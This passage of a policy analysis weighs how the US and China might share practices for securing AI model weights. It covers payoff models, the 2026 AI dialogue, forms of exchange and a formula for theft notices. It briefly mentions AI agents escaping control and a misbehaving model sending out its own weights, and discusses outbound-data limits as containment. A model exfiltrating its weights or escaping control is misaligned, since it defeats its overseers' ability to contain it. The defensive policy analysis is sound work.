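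For standards shared with an open China, $U = 1 - k(0 - 1) = 1 + k$, which is positive for any $k$. The more an American official cares about relative gains, the better this exchange looks, because China gets so little from it. Someone who fears Chinese gains should therefore see China's lack of secrets as a reason sharing general standards is safe, whereas the argument from unequal stakes treats it as a reason not to share. The two objections support each other only when China would gain insight into American defences, which is already reason enough to refuse to share site details.

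The relative-gains objection doesn't change the verdict on site details. The United States itself loses three or four points, so it should refuse even at $k = 0$. Only China gains from such a deal, though people sometimes describe it as one with unequal gains.

The formula subtracts Chinese points from American ones, although nobody knows how to compare the two, and it treats all of China's gains as equally threatening. Fewer criminal attacks on Chinese hospitals would not weaken the United States. Insight into American defences is far more threatening, and protection for secret Chinese weights falls somewhere between. An official could ignore harmless gains like the hospitals' and subtract only $k(P + G)$ from the American total. For standards shared with a closed China, that gives $2 - 3k$, so the United States should refuse once $k$ exceeds two-thirds. With an open China, the total stays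 at 1 for any $k$. This version is a stricter test of helping a closed China because it leaves out China's share of the common benefit and its costs, so the protection of secret weights becomes the main concern.

The political scientist Duncan Snidal showed in 1991 that the relative-gains objection loses much of its force when more than two states are involved, because a state that refuses to cooperate with one rival may fall behind others. If the United States rejected every exchange in which China gained more, it could leave both countries more exposed to theft by third parties.

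The weight this objection deserves depends on how much a lead in AI matters. RAND warns that a technical lead of a few months could become an important advantage if progress at leading laboratories speeds up greatly. An official who expects that should use a high $k$ and be wary of anything that helps a closed Chinese laboratory hide its progress. Someone who expects open models to keep catching up within months can use a lower $k$. In both cases, sharing published standards with developers that give away their best models would add very little to China's relative power.

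## Choosing the form of an exchange and noticing when it fails

The United States and China held official talks on AI risk in 2026, but neither government has publicly put weight security on the agenda. An exchange about it would have to be added to those talks or held separately.

### What the two governments have agreed

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closest to the subject in May, around the time of Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing, when he spoke of a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models" (quoted in MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Brookings Institution). A criminal group can get hold of a model by stealing the weights, opening an account under a false name, or downloading a published file. Weight security stops only the theft. Taken literally, Bessent's goal would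 also require Chinese developers to stop publishing strong models, and nothing suggests that Beijing agreed to that. AsiaOne describes the aim more loosely, as keeping bad actors from exploiting the most powerful models. On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026).

China and the United States held the first session of their AI dialogue in September as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent said Washington had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). The risks discussed included AI agents that escape control and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic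 news site Arab48.

After the Washington summit later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's brief account of the Chinese version, *Urgent* (2026), mentions neither theft nor weights, and neither do press accounts of the White House fact sheet. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

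In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command. He also mentioned the channel for alerts (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

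The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next session of the dialogue would take place on 27 November. Neither government appears to have published an account of that session.

Weight security is therefore missing from the public record of the talks. Officials may have discussed it privately, since the public texts are too short to list everything. But Trump's comments after the September summit suggest that he would resist sharing much. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying "I'm not looking to open it up" because, he said, the United States led by at least a year. Most estimates put open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, a much shorter gap. If he believes in the longer lead, he will also expect a leak to do more damage.

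### Whether weight theft belongs on the agenda

Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, has proposed that the two governments define red lines that neither should cross. His list includes model theft, the use of AI by third parties, AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity and military escalation by autonomous systems.

A red line against model theft would be hard to enforce. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking that promise. Governments can also deny theft by their own intelligence services, and a service that wanted a model for military use could argue that the 2015 wording did not apply. A promise about theft by third parties would be more credible, because it would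 not require either government to restrain its own spies.

MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines are too ambitious for now. They want government experts to meet regularly and exchange technical practices without trading concessions. They would also leave chip export controls and Chinese access to American models out of the talks. They argue against pressing China to restrict open releases because Beijing would see the pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry, and because Washington itself encourages American open models. They overstate Chinese openness by describing the country's models as almost all open-source, but their argument about Beijing's reaction doesn't depend on that.

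MacCarthy and Schonander suggest discussing techniques that keep AI models within safe environments and harden systems against attack, though their initial list of risks covers hacking, weapons and unreliable models, not weight security. Some of those techniques would also prevent weight theft. For example, if a server cannot send large files out of the building, neither an intruder nor a misbehaving model can use it to send out the weights. Both governments already say they worry about losing control of AI, so containing models may be an easier way to introduce weight security than theft, which sounds like an accusation.

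In The Wire China, Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper propose starting instead with a joint technical working group on open-weight models, which could later develop shared standards for the riskiest ones. They argue that this subject requires little trust because anyone can download an open model and test it. That advantage does not extend to weight security. A tester can examine a model that Moonshot has published, but can't learn from it how well Moonshot guarded the weights before release or whether the company still has a more dangerous version. The proposal does address the more common problem of criminals using models they can download.

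RAND recommends concentrating on nontechnical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting, because technical safety work can also make models more capable. This worry hardly applies to weight security, where the greater danger is exposing American defences. Even a nontechnical discussion can expose them if someone describes an actual laboratory. Whether the knowledge is public or private is therefore a better guide here than whether the subject is technical.

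Weight security would also fit within Chinese proposals that don't mention it. Yuyuan Tantian, the state-media outlet, wanted the November dialogue to settle how to grade risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what information to share (Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). Gilad Abiri suggested in Caixin, a Chinese business publication, that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. An open developer's weights are still secret then, so those requirements could include a duty to protect them without discouraging the release.

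### Four forms of exchange compared

An exchange could take at least four forms. The table is an inference from the published proposals, none of which compares them.

| Form | Who takes part | What they disclose | What the US gains | What China gains | What limits misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel publication of standards | Each country's standards bodies | Public documents | Chinese models become harder for criminals to steal | Clearer guidance for developers with secret weights | Each side reviews its own text before publication |
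| Expert talks outside government | Academics, standards engineers, former officials | Published research and the reasons behind it | Knowledge of Chinese practice, and useful contacts | Advice on which measures to adopt first | Nobody who knows a laboratory's defences attends |
| Notice of a theft by a third party | Officials who run the incident channel | That somebody stole a model, and what it can do | Warning when a Chinese model is stolen | Warning when an American model is stolen | A fixed form that omits the break-in |
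| Joint research on proving that weights are protected | University and standards researchers | A method and its test results | A way to check Chinese claims | A way to check American claims, and some technical knowledge | Work in public, on test equipment |

**Parallel publication** needs the least trust. MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the word "parallel" from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and use it for measures that each country would adopt whether or not the other did. Their example is a 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Both sides already favoured the policy, so they only had to negotiate the timing and context of the announcement.

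The two governments could do the same for weights. Washington could recommend that developers protect unreleased weights against theft by outsiders and staff, and Beijing could publish a similar recommendation on the same day. The change would be larger for China, because its companies' joint safety commitments don't mention weights. The word "unreleased" would matter in both texts, because without it Chinese developers might suspect that the standard was a step towards stopping open releases.

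American laboratories would gain little from this form, because they already have more detailed public advice. Most of the benefit would come from Chinese regulators, who could use the new text as a standard when inspecting companies.

**Expert talks** can explain what a published standard leaves out, such as why its authors preferred one measure to another. MacCarthy and Schonander write that at an official AI meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted to politics and trade. The organisers of an unofficial meeting can avoid this problem by choosing engineers from both countries.

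American organisers should assume that anything a Chinese participant hears may reach the Chinese state, and Chinese organisers will probably assume the same about the American government. Participants should therefore say only what they would be willing to publish. The organisers could enforce this rule by clearing papers beforehand and releasing a summary afterwards. The rule excludes some useful advice, but it means participants don't have to judge during a conversation whether a remark is safe.

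**Joint research** would try to answer a harder question: how one side could show that its weights are protected without showing how. Suppose a laboratory claims that its servers send out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour, the example limit from RAND's 2024 report. A visiting researcher attaches a counter that records only the total amount of data leaving. After 30 days the counter should show no more than

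$$400 \text{ KB} \times 24 \times 30 = 288 \text{ MB},$$

which is less than 0.03% of a one-terabyte weight file. Even if every byte had come from the weights, hardly any of the file could have left through that connection.

The counter would not catch a disk carried out in a bag, and each check added to close such gaps might reveal more about the building. The researchers could begin with a test server that held random numbers instead of a real model, so that a mistake would not put anyone's weights at risk.

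Joint research is more closely tied to Chinese release policy than the other forms of exchange. It reveals more than a published standard does, and under the payoff model, moderately sensitive exchanges may be worthwhile for the United States only if China has closed models to protect. Standards bodies could publish their texts now, with unofficial experts explaining them, while joint research could wait until more leading Chinese developers withhold their best weights.

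### A stolen model and an unknown thief

Suppose an American laboratory finds that an intruder has copied an unreleased model that can break into common types of server without human help. Nobody knows who took it, and the thief might be a criminal gang, a third country or China itself. Should the American government warn the Chinese government?

It is unclear whether the incident channel would cover such a case. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo says a likely reason for an alert is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the channel to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson divides incidents into accidents during research and deliberate attacks using AI. A theft fits neither category until somebody uses the model,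 and it may cause no visible harm for weeks. If the governments want warnings about stolen models, they should list theft as a separate reason for an alert.

The laboratory would first have to shut the intruder out and tell its own government. Triolo says that before the two governments can notify each other, both countries need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents at home. Without such rules, a laboratory might keep the theft quiet to protect its reputation, and officials would have nothing to pass on.

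Officials would then have to weigh two possibilities. If China did not steal the model, a warning gives Chinese hospitals and banks time to prepare, and fewer attacks succeed. If China did steal it, the warning tells the thief that the victim has noticed. Let $q$ be the probability that China is the thief, $B$ the benefit of warning an innocent China, and $K$ the cost of warning a guilty one. Sending the notice is worthwhile when

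$$(1-q)B > qK, \quad \text{or} \quad q < \frac{B}{B+K}.$$

The answer depends on what officials put in the notice. Suppose a full account of the theft has a benefit of 4 and a harm of 12, because it reveals how the laboratory detected the intruder. Officials should send it only if $q$ is below $4/16$, or 25%. A short notice that leaves out the break-in might have a benefit of 3 and a harm of 2, which raises the limit to $3/5$, or 60%.

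These scores are invented, but a rough value for $q$ shows how officials would use them. CrowdStrike linked 58% of state-sponsored intrusions against technology companies to China. If officials thought there was a 70% chance that a state had stolen the model, and had no better evidence about which state, they might put $q$ at $0.70 \times 0.58$, or about 41%. They should then send the short notice but not the full account. They should replace this estimate as soon as they have evidence from the break-in itself.

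To decide what belongs in the short notice, officials can ask whether each fact would help an innocent recipient more than a guilty one.

| Fact | Use to an innocent recipient | Use to the thief | In the notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody stole a model in a given month | Explains the need to prepare | Learns that the laboratory noticed | Yes, once the intruder is locked out |
| The kinds of attack it can carry out | Shows which systems to protect first | Little, since the thief can test it | Yes, in general terms |
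| A software flaw the model found | Allows an urgent repair | May learn of a new target | Only when a repair is available |
| How the intruder got in | Little | Learns which weaknesses the laboratory has found | No |
| Which alarm detected the theft | Almost none | Learns what to avoid next time | No |
| Suspects and the evidence against them | May help an investigation | Learns how investigators are tracking the theft | No |

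A safe notice might be as short as this invented example:

> An unknown party obtained a copy of an unreleased AI model in February. The model can break into mail servers and remote-access systems without human help. Operators should install current updates and replace old passwords and keys. We will send another message within seven days.

The notice leaves out the laboratory's name because, although the thief already knows whose model it is, other intruders might see a recent theft as a sign of weak defences.

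Even this short notice creates a risk that the formula leaves out. If a gang stole the model, China would learn from the notice that a copy was circulating and might try to buy it or steal it from the gang. The United States would face the same temptation after a theft from a Chinese laboratory. The two governments could promise in advance not to acquire stolen models they learned about through the channel. Neither could fully verify such a promise, but a government that broke it would probably stop receiving warnings from the other.

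Chinese open releases would make the exchange of theft notices less balanced. A warning about a stolen Chinese model would be of little use if the developer was about to publish the same weights. American laboratories have more secret models worth stealing, so the United States would probably send more notices than it received, even if China reported every serious theft.

The channel was far from ready for a case like this when Bessent spoke in November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement had specified who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Officials could test a notice form on an imaginary theft before they needed it for a real one.

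### Signs that an exchange is failing

Questions about site details are the earliest warning. Someone might ask whether laboratories should limit outgoing data, then what limit is practical, and later whether backup traffic counts towards it. An engineer who wanted to follow the advice might ask all three in good faith, but the answers could show a thief which connection to use. The organisers should keep one record of every question and answer from all the meetings and have somebody outside the talks review it. A single inappropriate question may be a mistake, but several people asking it again after a refusal is a better reason to suspend the talks.

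An exchange in which only one side contributes is harder to judge. In May, Bessent said the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI and "roll those out to the world" (AsiaOne). In September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called for relations based on respect, fairness and equality (Xinhua's Japanese service). If American experts only taught and Chinese experts only listened, the American government might take this as proof that it was leading, while the Chinese government might take it as proof that the Americans did not treat China as an equal.

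Public standards are just as useful if only one side contributes. In expert talks, a delegation that always asks questions and never explains its own practice may be there to collect information. The organisers could require a paper from each side before every meeting. For theft notices, they should check whether each government reported the thefts that later became public, rather than count the notices each sent, since American laboratories have more worth stealing.

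The talks would also fail if Washington used them to press China to close its models. Bessent has called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that attackers use them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. American officials could easily move from asking Chinese developers to guard unreleased weights to asking them not to release weights. Chinese participants would then have reason to suspect even sound security recommendations. If Washington wants to discuss limits on open releases, it should do so in separate talks, such as the working group Loke and Casper propose.

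Beijing could misuse the talks too. The first AI session took place as part of trade consultations, and China's ministries objected when the United States tightened its chip rules on 16 November. If Chinese negotiators offered to report thefts in return for more chips, or American negotiators withheld warnings to win a trade concession, protection against criminals would depend on an unrelated dispute.

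Theft by a participant would be the most serious failure, and people may disagree about whether it has happened. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had already accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. The word "steal" can cover distillation as well as copying weights. The two sides should agree in advance on what counts as theft, or one may think the exchange has failed while the other thinks it is working.

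If investigators had good evidence that China had copied an American laboratory's weights, the United States should stop expert talks and joint research until it knew whether anything said in them had helped the theft. It could keep publishing standards, and it should keep the incident channel open. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when tensions are high, provided that it protects sensitive information. The two countries might also need it if a criminal gang stole the next model.
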